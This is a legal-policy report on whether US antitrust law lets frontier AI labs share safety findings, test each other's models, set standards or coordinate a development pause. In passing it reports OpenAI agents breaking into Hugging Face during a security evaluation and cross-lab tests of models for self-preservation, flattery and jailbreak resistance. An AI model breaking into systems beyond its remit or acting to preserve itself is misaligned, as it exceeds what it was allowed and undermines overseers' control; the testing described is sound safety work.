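# Political influence on antitrust enforcement and the legal room for AI labs to cooperate on safety

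## What does antitrust law forbid, and what do AI labs want to do together?

Antitrust law is meant to keep companies competing with one another. In the United States, its main sources are the Sherman Act of 1890 and the Clayton Act of 1914. Courts are especially suspicious of deals between rivals, because rivals that stop competing can charge more and offer less. Several frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, say that competition pushes them to cut safety work and that the law against collusion makes it risky to agree on a remedy.

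Suppose two labs have each finished a model and could spend three more months testing it. If both test, neither loses ground. If one tests while the other ships, the lab that ships takes the customers. Each lab therefore does better by shipping, whatever its rival does, so both ship, although both would have preferred that both test. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A binding promise between the two labs would solve it, but antitrust law restricts promises between competitors about when to sell.

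People inside the labs have described something close to this. OpenAI's charter warns of a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work until May 2024, complained that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead 2026), by Nicholas Felstead, an antitrust lawyer at the Center for Law & AI Risk, quotes both. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but thinks a careful company can raise other companies' standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he says he asked new recruits to tell the firms they had turned down which safety practice had drawn them to Anthropic, and that those firms then took more interest in the practice. This is his account of his own company, and he doesn't measure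 how strong the effect is.

The labs' request became concrete in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 lab employees had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, if one became necessary. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed that labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and conceded that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support. Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026)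 reported that Amodei wanted a narrow waiver to let competitors hold safety talks. Governments would have to permit the talks but would not need to join them.

The Trump administration called the companies' bid "moat-digging", meaning that the leaders wanted protection from newcomers. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, a statute that takes defined conduct outside the antitrust laws. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable on its face, since a slowdown agreed among the leaders would spare them some of the cost of racing one another. But the safety concern may still be real, because the same agreement could serve both purposes.

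### Section 1 and its tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, the words would cover ordinary business contracts, since every contract restricts someone, so the Supreme Court has long read them as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must first prove an agreement. Section 1 does not apply to a lab that decides by itself to hold back a model, even if rivals watch and then do the same. But an agreement need not be written, and a court can infer one from what companies say and do.

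Some agreements are per se illegal, meaning that a court condemns them without hearing any justification. Price-fixing is the standard example. Courts usually treat agreements to divide up customers the same way, along with output restrictions, in which competitors agree to make, develop or release less than they otherwise would. If the only two bakeries in a town agree to bake a third fewer loaves each, they lose the case once a plaintiff proves the agreement. They cannot argue that the new price of bread was fair, or that their bakers needed relief from dangerous night shifts.

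Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement hurt competition, for example by raising prices or making products worse. The companies can then show a benefit to competition, such as a product that none of them could offer alone. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Sports teams, for example, agree on the size of the field and the number of players, which limits how they compete, but without such rules they would have no games to sell. For that reason, the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule to the NCAA's limits on televised football games in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), but it still struck them down under the rule of reason.

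An ancillary restraint is a limit on competition that a legitimate joint project reasonably needs, and courts judge it under the rule of reason even where the same limit would be illegal by itself. In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City* (1985), an appliance retailer and a seller of lumber and tools had agreed to build a shared store and to stay out of each other's main product lines there. Neither had much reason to invest in the building if the other would be a direct rival next door. The appeals court therefore treated the promise not to compete as part of the project, and Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that the rule of reason is the norm when cooperation "contributes to productivity through integration of efforts". If the two shops had made the same promise without sharing a building, it would have been a plain division of the market.

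For AI labs, much depends on which of these descriptions a court accepts and what it counts as a benefit. Courts count a better or cheaper product, but they may not count preventing danger, since the Supreme Court rejected a public-safety defense from an engineers' association in 1978.

### How the government reviews mergers

Companies can also end competition between them by combining. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, and merger review is the government's examination of a proposed deal before it closes. It runs in a few steps:

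1. The parties to a deal above a set value file a notice with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and then wait, usually for 30 days. One of the two agencies takes the case.
2. If the deal worries the agency, it demands documents and data in what lawyers call a second request. This stops the clock, and the investigation often lasts many months.
3. The agency lets the deal proceed, settles on conditions such as the sale of a business unit, or sues to block it.

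The agencies can still challenge a merger after they clear it and it closes, but two labs that wanted to merge would at least know where to file and roughly when to expect a response. There is no such routine for labs that want to agree on a safety measure. They can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement, but no law requires them to ask, and many companies act first and learn the legal answer in court. An investigation of a safety pact would fall under conduct enforcement, the agencies' cases about how companies behave rather than what they buy.

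### Who can sue

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead 2025) describes four kinds of plaintiff that can enforce these rules. The Justice Department and the FTC bring civil cases, but only the Justice Department can prosecute crimes. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their own states' antitrust statutes. Private businesses and individuals can also sue, and they bring most antitrust suits.

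A private plaintiff who wins recovers treble damages, or three times the proven loss, plus legal fees. This is meant to make suing worthwhile and collusion unprofitable. If a court found that a pact between four labs had cost their subscribers $200 million, the damages would be $600 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the four. Federal law gives private plaintiffs four years to sue. The usual limit for a criminal case is five years, so even if the Justice Department tolerates an agreement today, it could still prosecute after an election brings in a new administration.

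A friendly federal agency therefore cannot protect a company fully. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, lists what a lab's general counsel would have to weigh before signing a pause agreement, including years of litigation, class actions that follow on from other cases, and state attorneys general, who are not bound by federal enforcement choices. Both private plaintiffs and state attorneys general were active in 2026. On September 18, four consumers, who needed no agency's permission to sue, filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege an agreement to slow development and ask for treble damages and a court order, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The customers allegedly harmed are paying subscribers, according to ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI,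 SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Oregon's attorney general also sought a 60-day pause on the $111 billion combination of Paramount and Warner Bros. after the Justice Department approved it, according to Bode, in *antitrust reform*, a series of fiercely critical posts on the technology site Techdirt.

### Five rungs of cooperation

"Working together on safety" covers activities with very different legal risks. These activities can be ranked by how much of their freedom to act alone the labs must give up.

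| Rung | What the labs do | What customers or smaller rivals could lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sharing safety findings | Tell one another about dangerous behavior, near-misses and test methods | Little, unless the talk strays into prices or release plans |
| 2. Testing each other's models | Run their own safety tests on a rival's system | The uncertainty about rivals' products that keeps labs competing |
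| 3. Common standards | Adopt the same tests and thresholds | Variety, and a place in the market for firms that cannot afford to comply |
| 4. Agreed delays in release | Hold back finished models for a set time or until they pass a test | Earlier access to better products |
| 5. Coordinated pause | Stop or slow development or release, usually at a danger threshold | Whatever the halted work would have produced |

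The labs already cooperate in limited ways. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an arrangement for sharing safety information. The same year, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models. They tested only public models, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain the limit. That is a guess, and trade secrecy would explain it equally well. Testing unreleased models would help safety more, because testers could find flaws before release, but it would also show each lab what its rival is about to sell.

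Legal risk rises from sharing findings to agreeing on a pause mainly because the subject of the agreement changes. Labs that swap findings or test results still decide separately what to build and when to sell it. A common standard begins to shape the product. An agreed delay or pause replaces those separate decisions, and customers get less or get it later, which is what courts mean by an output restriction. The benefits also become harder to defend. Shared test methods improve what the labs sell, a benefit courts know how to credit. The benefit of a pause is preventing a disaster, and much of that benefit would go to people who never bought anything from the labs.

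A court would not decide a case by the rung alone. A meeting on rung 1 at which engineers swap launch dates could be more legally risky than a two-week hold on rung 4 that gives a partner time to finish a joint test, because the labs could fairly argue that the hold is an ancillary restraint. The top two rungs differ in that an agreed delay applies to an existing model, while a coordinated pause can extend to the research behind the next one. Amodei's limits on the rate of progress belong on the top rung because labs that agree to go slower are still agreeing to develop less, even though he rejects a full stop to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable" in his November essay. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure open to the industry, and also the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

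People disagree about how much antitrust law holds the labs back. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination current law permits. That December, the agencies instead withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had stood since 2000. But Miller, an antitrust lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the labs have more room for joint safety work than the talk of a waiver suggests. Altman's statement in September that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption suggests the same. The law probably does deter cooperation on the top two rungs, but much less on the bottom two.

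### Two separate worries about politics

Politics can affect both merger review and cooperation between AI labs. Political favor may decide which AI deals go through, and hostile officials or doubt about the law may stop labs from cooperating in useful ways.

Politicization here means deciding antitrust matters by political loyalty, lobbying or unrelated policy aims instead of effects on competition. A new administration that distrusts large mergers more than the last one did, and applies that view equally to allies and opponents, has changed policy without politicizing it. Because the definition depends on the reason for a decision, the outcome alone is weak evidence of politicization. When the Trump administration dismissed the labs' exemption as "moat-digging", it made an argument about competition, which would count as politicization only if the real reason was something else. Outsiders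 seldom know the real reason, and this matters more as the White House gains control over the agencies.

Labs may hesitate to cooperate even without political pressure. A lab's lawyers may advise against a joint test because the guidelines have been withdrawn and private plaintiffs can recover triple damages. Political goodwill also protects a lab less here than in merger review. If an administration clears a lab's acquisition, the deal will usually close unless a state objects. But if it promises not to prosecute labs for agreeing to a pause, their subscribers can still sue.

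## Which kinds of safety cooperation are already lawful?

US antitrust law has no special rule for AI labs that compare safety findings. A court would apply the rules for any competitors who exchange information, and judges developed those rules in cases about cardboard boxes, plasterboard and oil-company salaries.

### Sharing information

The companies in *United States v. Container Corp.* (1969) shipped about 90% of the corrugated boxes made in the southeastern United States. When one wanted to know what a rival had last charged or quoted a particular customer, it asked, and the rival usually answered, expecting the same favor later. The companies never agreed on a price, and they traded information only now and then. The Supreme Court still found an agreement to share prices, because a company that asked for a price was implicitly offering to give one in return. It held the exchange unlawful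 because it had kept prices close together, even though prices were falling.

The majority relied on the market having few large sellers, nearly identical products and buyers who bought only for their immediate needs. Three justices dissented, noting that a newcomer could start making boxes for $50,000 to $75,000 and that the number of manufacturers had grown from 30 to 51 in eight years. They therefore saw no reason to assume that the sellers would stop undercutting one another.

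The opinion left lower courts unsure whether sharing prices was per se illegal. In *United States v. United States Gypsum Company* (1978), a criminal case about sellers who told one another their current prices, the Supreme Court settled that it was not. The justices explained that such exchanges can sometimes make a market more competitive, and told judges to look mainly at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information.

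The Second Circuit's *Todd v. Exxon Corp* (2001) shows how a court does this. Roberta Todd, who sued on behalf of current and former Exxon employees, alleged that fourteen oil and petrochemical companies had held down professional salaries by sharing detailed pay data. The appeals court let her case go ahead without deciding whether she was right. Then-Judge Sonia Sotomayor's opinion went through the questions a court should ask.

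One factor is the period the information covers. Past prices are the safest to share, and current prices are riskier. Future prices are especially suspicious because rivals can use them to coordinate their next moves. Another factor is how detailed the information is. Companies learn little about any one rival from an industry average, but they can use a named company's figures to check whether it is keeping to an unspoken deal. The oil companies had sent their data through a consulting firm, which combined the figures, but some of the results covered as few as three companies. Finally, the court asked how easily companies in the market could follow one another's lead. This is easier when there are few of them and their products are alike.

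In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said that concentration did not seem to be a problem because there were "at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Five is far fewer than the eighteen box companies or the fourteen oil companies. Models differ more than boxes, and the labs keep overtaking one another, both of which would make coordination harder. Still, the labs probably can't rely on the number of competitors to protect them, so their legal position depends on what they share.

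A lab might send a rival either a report of a jailbreak (a trick that makes a model ignore its safeguards) or its own release schedule for the next year.

| What a court would ask | Jailbreak report | Release schedule |
|---|---|---|
| How sensitive is it? | It describes a flaw that the rival can look for in its own model | It shows when a competitor will start selling a new product |
| How current is it? | Current, but about a model already on sale | About the future |
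| How aggregated is it? | The lab can leave out the model's name | It means little without the lab's name |
| How concentrated is the market? | A handful of labs, but the report gives them no reason to compete less | A handful of labs, each of which could change its plans to match |

Sharing the release schedule could help safety too. A lab that knows its rival will not ship before March can spend January and February on testing. But the lab does the extra testing only because it no longer fears losing customers in those months, so the safety benefit and the harm to competition have the same cause. The Second Circuit has also explained that an exchange of information can be illegal by itself and can also be evidence of a hidden agreement. If labs swapped launch dates and then all slowed down, they would find it harder to argue that each had decided alone.

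Some safety information falls between these examples. A lab that warns other labs that its newest model can help design a pathogen also reveals how advanced the model is. It could reduce the legal risk by leaving out the model's name or by telling the government instead of its rivals. Using a go-between to remove names would help less than in a larger industry, because there are so few labs that the others could often guess the source.

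### The Frontier Model Forum and distillation

The Frontier Model Forum appears to have designed its sharing arrangement with these rules in mind. Its staff spent about a year working out the scope with the member companies' experts and lawyers, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Members may share information about flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. None of these categories covers prices or release plans, although information about capabilities could reveal something about a lab's progress.

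The agreement also limits how members may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, such as improving safeguards, designing safety tests and preparing for incidents. In *Todd*, by contrast, the companies allegedly assured one another that they would use the data to set salaries. A product manager may still remember what a rival's report revealed, but a written limit would help the labs show a court the purpose of the exchange.

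In the first year of the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing arrangement, members shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum also used the arrangement to develop test data and guidance for prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful ends in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum says that sharing has led to concrete improvements at member firms, but the update doesn't include the number of reports or an example of a model that became safer, so outsiders can't judge the size of the effect. The Forum plans to try sharing with frontier companies outside its membership.

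Distillation put more strain on the arrangement. It uses the outputs of a more advanced "teacher" model to improve a less advanced "student" (Toner, 2026, written testimony to the Senate). Companies often do this legitimately with their own models, but US labs accuse Chinese competitors of doing it on an industrial scale, against the labs' terms of service. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee that the student can gain the teacher's abilities without its safeguards (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

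By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Two months later, Meserole told the subcommittee that antitrust law had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it (transcript in Hendrix, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, 2026). He also said that US models' lead over foreign ones had shrunk from 12 to 18 months to about four to six months. He thought distillation was part of the reason but did not estimate how large a part.

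Treating detection and countermeasures differently makes some legal sense. A lab that tells others which accounts and patterns of use look suspicious is issuing something like a fraud warning, and each lab can still decide whether to close an account. The Supreme Court accepted a similar exchange in 1925, when cement manufacturers shared details of particular customers to protect themselves from contractors who ordered more cement than a job needed. In *Container*, the Court distinguished that case from the box makers' exchange because the cement companies were defending themselves against fraud.

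Countering distillation could require more than warnings. If every lab agreed to refuse the same customer, a plaintiff could call it a group boycott, and courts have treated some group boycotts as per se illegal. The labs might also agree to limit what all customers can see, which would affect people who had copied nothing. But labs could discuss much of the subject without any such agreement. Their engineers could compare technical defenses, much as they do with jailbreaks, and leave each lab to choose its own. If members also avoided comparing defenses, they were probably more cautious than the law required.

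### Testing each other's models

In the 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks, followed instructions in the right order of priority and avoided made-up answers, among other things. Anthropic tested whether GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini flattered users, tried to preserve themselves or were willing to help with harmful requests. Both labs switched off some of the external filters they normally use with their models, so that the tests would measure the models themselves.

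Each lab published findings unflattering to its own models. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one hallucination test, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often and got more wrong. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with misuse, but that o3 behaved as well as or better than Claude overall. The tests were artificial, and each lab knew its own models better than its rival's, so the scores are a poor basis for ranking the companies. They are better evidence that a competitor's tests can reveal weaknesses worth fixing.

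The antitrust risk of the labs testing each other's models was low because anyone could buy access to the models, so the tests showed each lab little about its rival's future plans, and both labs published what they found. The labs might need to promise not to use the results in advertising, which would limit competition a little, but they could defend the promise as an ancillary restraint because few companies would agree to the tests without it.

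Tests of unreleased models are harder to defend, because they could show roughly when a rival's next product will arrive and sometimes what it costs to run. This is the kind of information about the future that worried the court in *Todd*. The testers' company could then rush out a competing model or decide it had less need to hurry. An independent tester could avoid much of this problem by reporting only to the developer. The labs could also use a clean team, a small group that sees confidential data but takes no part in product decisions. Companies planning a merger already use such teams to review each other's data before the deal closes.

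A lab also has a commercial reason to refuse a rival's staff broad access to an unreleased model, because they could save its outputs and distill it.

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so that they could fix their own systems first. Roughly 50 large companies received the model, according to Representative Andy Ogles in the hearing transcript by Hendrix. At the same hearing, Jack Cable, who runs the software security company Corridor, said that software makers had fixed only 6% of the 1,500 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had disclosed to them.

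Glasswing is cooperation on safety, but it raises fewer problems under Section 1 than an agreement between labs would. Anthropic decided on its own how widely to sell its model, and no rival lab had to promise to hold back a model. Its agreements with recipients were between a supplier and its customers, and courts usually judge such agreements under the rule of reason. A plaintiff would have a better case if one of the chosen companies had persuaded Anthropic to leave out a competitor.

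### Common standards

A safety standard can be just a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing how models behave. It could also include a threshold, such as the score at which a model needs extra safeguards. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to standards because standards can help customers. A hospital choosing between two models can compare them more easily if both have been run on the same benchmark, and a small developer can use that benchmark instead of creating its own. PYMNTS's *Competitor Collaborations In the Age of AI* (2026) also lists better security and less duplicated work among the benefits of joint safety and standards projects. Felstead notes that federal law expressly applies the rule of reason to organizations that develop standards. He suggests that an outside auditor shared by several labs might qualify, but leaves the point for further research.

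The same features can make collusion easier. In *Todd*, the oil companies had built a survey that matched jobs at different firms so that they could compare salaries, which would otherwise have been hard. The Second Circuit treated this as a sign that they could coordinate pay. A safety benchmark is much less worrying because it doesn't compare prices and customers can also use the scores. But a standard that set the size of next year's models, or when labs could sell them, would be an output restriction even if its members called it a benchmark.

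A standard can also shut rivals out. Suppose five large labs write a test that costs $20 million per model, and cloud companies then agree to host only models that have passed. The large labs could easily pay, but a startup with a safe model might be unable to afford the test and so never reach its customers. Courts have held standards bodies liable when members misused them against a competitor, so the labs would need to show that the cost and the hosting rule were necessary for safety.

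Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder example. Suppose a standard required every developer to monitor how people use its models and block misuse. A company that sells access over the internet can do that, but a company that has released its weights no longer controls how people use them. The requirement might be good safety policy, but it would also remove some of the large labs' cheapest competitors. Under the rule of reason, a court would ask whether a less restrictive standard would reduce the danger as much, such as testing what a model can do with its safeguards removed.

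Labs could lower these risks by letting smaller companies help write the standard, publishing the evidence for each threshold and letting each developer decide whether to adopt the standard. The Frontier Model Forum's membership is a weakness here. Neither SpaceXAI nor any startup belongs to it, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. This matters little while the Forum mainly shares warnings, but it would matter more if customers or regulators began to judge whether a company is responsible by comparing it with the Forum's members.

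### Does antitrust law deter safety cooperation?

The law therefore seems to leave considerable room on the three lower rungs. Yet the Just Security article calls antitrust fears a central reason that developers don't work together more. According to the article, employees of leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers in off-the-record meetings. It adds that researchers who discover a risk may need to contact another lab at once, while a business review letter often takes months. The article concedes that competition and personal rivalries may also hold the labs back. It was written by people with a stake in the question, who drafted a proposal for legislation and advised the sponsors of a bill now before Congress.

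In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share information about cyber threats because advisers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies said that the law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing. Their finding is better evidence that lawyers can deter lawful cooperation than the labs' own complaints are, because the agencies had no exemption to gain. It doesn't show how often this happens in AI.

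The Forum's sharing agreement and the labs' joint tests both came in 2025, after the federal guidelines were withdrawn at the end of 2024. The withdrawal should have made lawyers more nervous. Legal uncertainty may have made both projects narrower, but it didn't stop them.

Commercial rivalry could explain much of the remaining reluctance to share safety findings. A lab that publishes a finding on its own makes no agreement with anyone, so Section 1 gives it no reason to keep the finding secret. Some findings are too dangerous to publish, but a lab that withholds a harmless one is probably protecting its research or its reputation. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on a discussion forum, suggests that private channels could help because decision-makers may worry less about publicity if only other labs see the research. The Frontier Model Forum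 lists both competitive disadvantage and legal liability among the fears that discourage sharing.

Lawyers may also be more cautious than the law requires. A lawyer who approves a joint project that ends in treble damages will have to explain the decision, but hardly anyone will blame a lawyer for blocking a project that might have improved safety. This would fit Miller's view that the labs already have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests. If the law forbids useful cooperation, Congress would have to change it. If lawyers overestimate the risk, clear guidance might solve much of the problem. If the labs don't want to help their rivals, neither step would achieve much.

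The labs' reported lack of cooperation against distillation is the best evidence that antitrust law deters them, because rivalry explains it poorly. Every leading US lab loses when an outsider copies its model, so the labs have a shared commercial reason to cooperate, yet Meserole said they had not discussed countermeasures. He runs an organization that the labs fund, and he was asking Congress for clearer antitrust guidance, so his account isn't neutral, but it is specific and he gave it under oath.

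Better evidence on whether fear of antitrust law keeps labs from sharing safety information would come from cases where the legal risk changes but the rivalry between labs stays the same. A 2015 law already protects companies that share certain information about cyber threats. If labs readily share that information but hold back equally sensitive warnings about biological misuse, fear of antitrust law is a likely cause, but if they hold back both, it probably isn't. Researchers could also count the Forum's reports before and after any new federal guidance.

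The labs could provide some of this evidence themselves. Legal advice is usually confidential, which is one reason the debate relies so heavily on anonymous remarks. But a lab could publish how many joint safety projects its staff proposed in a year, how many its lawyers rejected and how many its managers rejected for business reasons. It could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a regular program of joint tests, for which a wait of several months would matter less than in an emergency. If a lab called antitrust law the main obstacle but never asked for a letter, outsiders would have some reason to doubt its claim.

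## Would an agreement to pause or slow development be illegal?

Once labs agree on when to release models or how fast to develop them, they can no longer argue that each makes those decisions independently. No US court has decided whether AI labs may agree to a safety pause. A judge would have to rely on older cases about football broadcasts, engineers, dentists and defense lawyers, most of which favor a plaintiff challenging the pause.

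### The case for per se illegality

A pause agreed between competitors is, in form, an output restriction. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, the Supreme Court wrote that such restrictions are ordinarily per se illegal because they are so likely to harm competition. The NCAA, which runs most American college sports, had capped how many football games colleges could sell to television. The Court found that the cap reduced the supply of games and raised their price.

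The Court did not apply the per se rule to the NCAA because college football could not exist without some common restraints. The labs can't make that argument, since they have sold rival models for years without agreeing on when to release them. The Justice Department argued in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae in Support of Affirmance* that the per se rule was the wrong test but that the television plan was illegal anyway. The Court agreed on both points.

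If a court applied the per se rule to a pause, evidence that the models were dangerous would not help the labs. The argument for applying the rule is strong when labs agree to hold back finished models, because customers lose a product that already exists. It is somewhat weaker when labs agree to halt training, because nobody knows whether the training would have produced anything worth buying.

### Why safety is a weak defense

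If a judge did consider the labs' reasons, a line of Supreme Court decisions would count against any argument that competition itself does harm. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). According to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry on the case, the society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss prices before a client had chosen an engineer. The engineers argued that bidding on price would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Court answered that Congress had already decided in favor of competition, and that judges may not ask whether competition is good or bad for a particular industry. It also listed safety among the things that competition improves.

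The labs' main argument for a pause is that racing for customers pushes them to cut safety work, much as the engineers argued that bidding would push them to cut corners. The engineers could also point to risks to outsiders, since most people who drive across a bridge never hired its engineer. Describing the race more persuasively therefore brings a lab closer to the defense that the Court rejected.

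Later cases rejected some variations of the safety defense. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), a group of dentists agreed not to send X-rays to insurers, who used them to decide which treatments to pay for. The dentists argued that insurers relying on X-rays would make bad decisions about patients' care. The Court applied the rule of reason and still ruled against them, because insurers and patients were entitled to decide for themselves what information they wanted.

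In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled on a boycott by about 100 lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C. In 1983 they stopped taking new cases until the city raised their pay, which was $20 an hour for work outside court. The Court was willing to assume that the raise had given their clients a better defense, but it still found the boycott per se illegal. Justice John Paul Stevens compared the per se rule to a ban on stunt flying over crowded areas, which covers even the flights that hurt nobody.

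In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against NCAA limits on education-related benefits for college athletes. The NCAA had asked for more lenient treatment under antitrust law because it pursued educational aims. The Court said that anyone who wants a social goal to override the Sherman Act should ask Congress.

Safety is therefore a weak defense under the rule of reason and no defense under the per se rule. Still, none of these cases involved a danger on the scale that the labs describe. Felstead suggests that a court might treat a monitored pause more leniently if a failed safety test triggered it, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any transaction. That is possible, but trial judges must follow Supreme Court precedent, and only the justices could make an exception for extreme danger.

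### What the labs could argue instead

The labs' best argument is that a delay is an ancillary restraint, like the promise between the two shops in *Polk Bros.* This argument doesn't depend on competition being dangerous. Suppose the labs were jointly testing a new tool for monitoring models, and each agreed not to release the models under test until the work ended. They would need a real joint project, with shared staff, money or data, and a delay no longer than the project required. The argument is strong for a hold of a few weeks on particular models but weak for a general slowdown, because the labs could run the same tests while they trained other models.

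The labs could also argue that a pause makes the product better, since some customers would prefer a model that has had three more months of testing. A plaintiff would reply that any lab can test for longer by itself and advertise that it did. The labs could answer that customers can't judge how safe a model is, so a careful lab gets little reward.

The Supreme Court gave some weight to this kind of reasoning in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), a case about limits on dentists' advertising. It held, five to four, that the lower court should have examined the limits' effects more closely, because patients have trouble judging dental care and the limits might therefore help competition. The argument is moderately strong for the labs. It could persuade a judge to use the rule of reason, but the labs would then have to show that customers value the extra safety more than earlier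 access.

Judges also hesitate to apply the per se rule to arrangements that are new to them. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), thousands of composers had licensed their songs through one organization for a single fee. This was literally price-fixing, but the Court declined to condemn it per se, partly because no composer could offer a license to play any song alone. Felstead lists judges' lack of experience among the reasons a court might not apply the per se rule to a pause, and cites *Board of Regents*. But the Court said in that case that its decision did not rest on inexperience, and added in a footnote that limits on price and output are usually suspect whatever the industry. Two years earlier, it had rejected doctors' argument that judges knew too little about health care to condemn their agreement on fees.

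The labs would therefore have to show that a safety pause is a new kind of agreement rather than a familiar kind in a new industry. They would have a fair chance if specific test results triggered and ended the pause, but little chance if they simply agreed to go slower.

The weakest legal argument for a pause is that it would protect people who never bought a model, though that may be the best moral reason for one. The rule of reason counts only benefits to competition, and preventing a pandemic is not one. Courts have not settled whether a benefit to competition in one market can excuse harm in another, a question the Supreme Court left open in *Alston*. Even if it can, that would not help the labs much, because saving lives does not benefit competition in any market.

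### Four versions of a pausing scheme

The labs' chances also depend on how they design the pause. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, contains the most developed plan. Under it, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops work on similar models and holds back related research. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same. The developers then study the capability and add safeguards, and resume work only when the models meet safety thresholds.

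Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to put this into practice, and Felstead assesses how antitrust law would apply to each.

| Version | What holds the labs to it | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because the labs have agreed to nothing |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the labs | High, because rivals promise one another to produce less |
| Mutual auditor | Each lab's separate contract with the same outside auditor | Medium to high, because one lab's failed test stops its rivals' work |
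| Legal requirement | A statute or regulation | Very low, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

A voluntary pause is lawful but may achieve little. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, asked all labs to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused.

Felstead considers the mutual auditor more defensible than a direct agreement, because an independent auditor with fixed tests leaves the labs little room to collude. The auditor arrangement may be riskier than that suggests. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), the retailer had made separate deals with toymakers to limit what they sold to warehouse clubs. Each toymaker took part on the understanding that its rivals would too, so the appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the toymakers had in effect agreed with one another.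 Labs that signed matching contracts with one auditor, each knowing that the others had signed, would be in a similar position. The auditor arrangement would be much safer if a failed test stopped only the lab that failed it, but that lab would then fall behind the others.

A law requiring labs to pause or slow development would avoid the antitrust problem because the labs would not need an agreement with each other. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust liability since 1961, so the labs may also ask Congress for such a law together.

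### Why an effective pause is easy to prove

Each lab would gain most if the others stopped and it carried on, so each will want assurance that the others will stop too. In an essay that Felstead discusses, Anthropic said that several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

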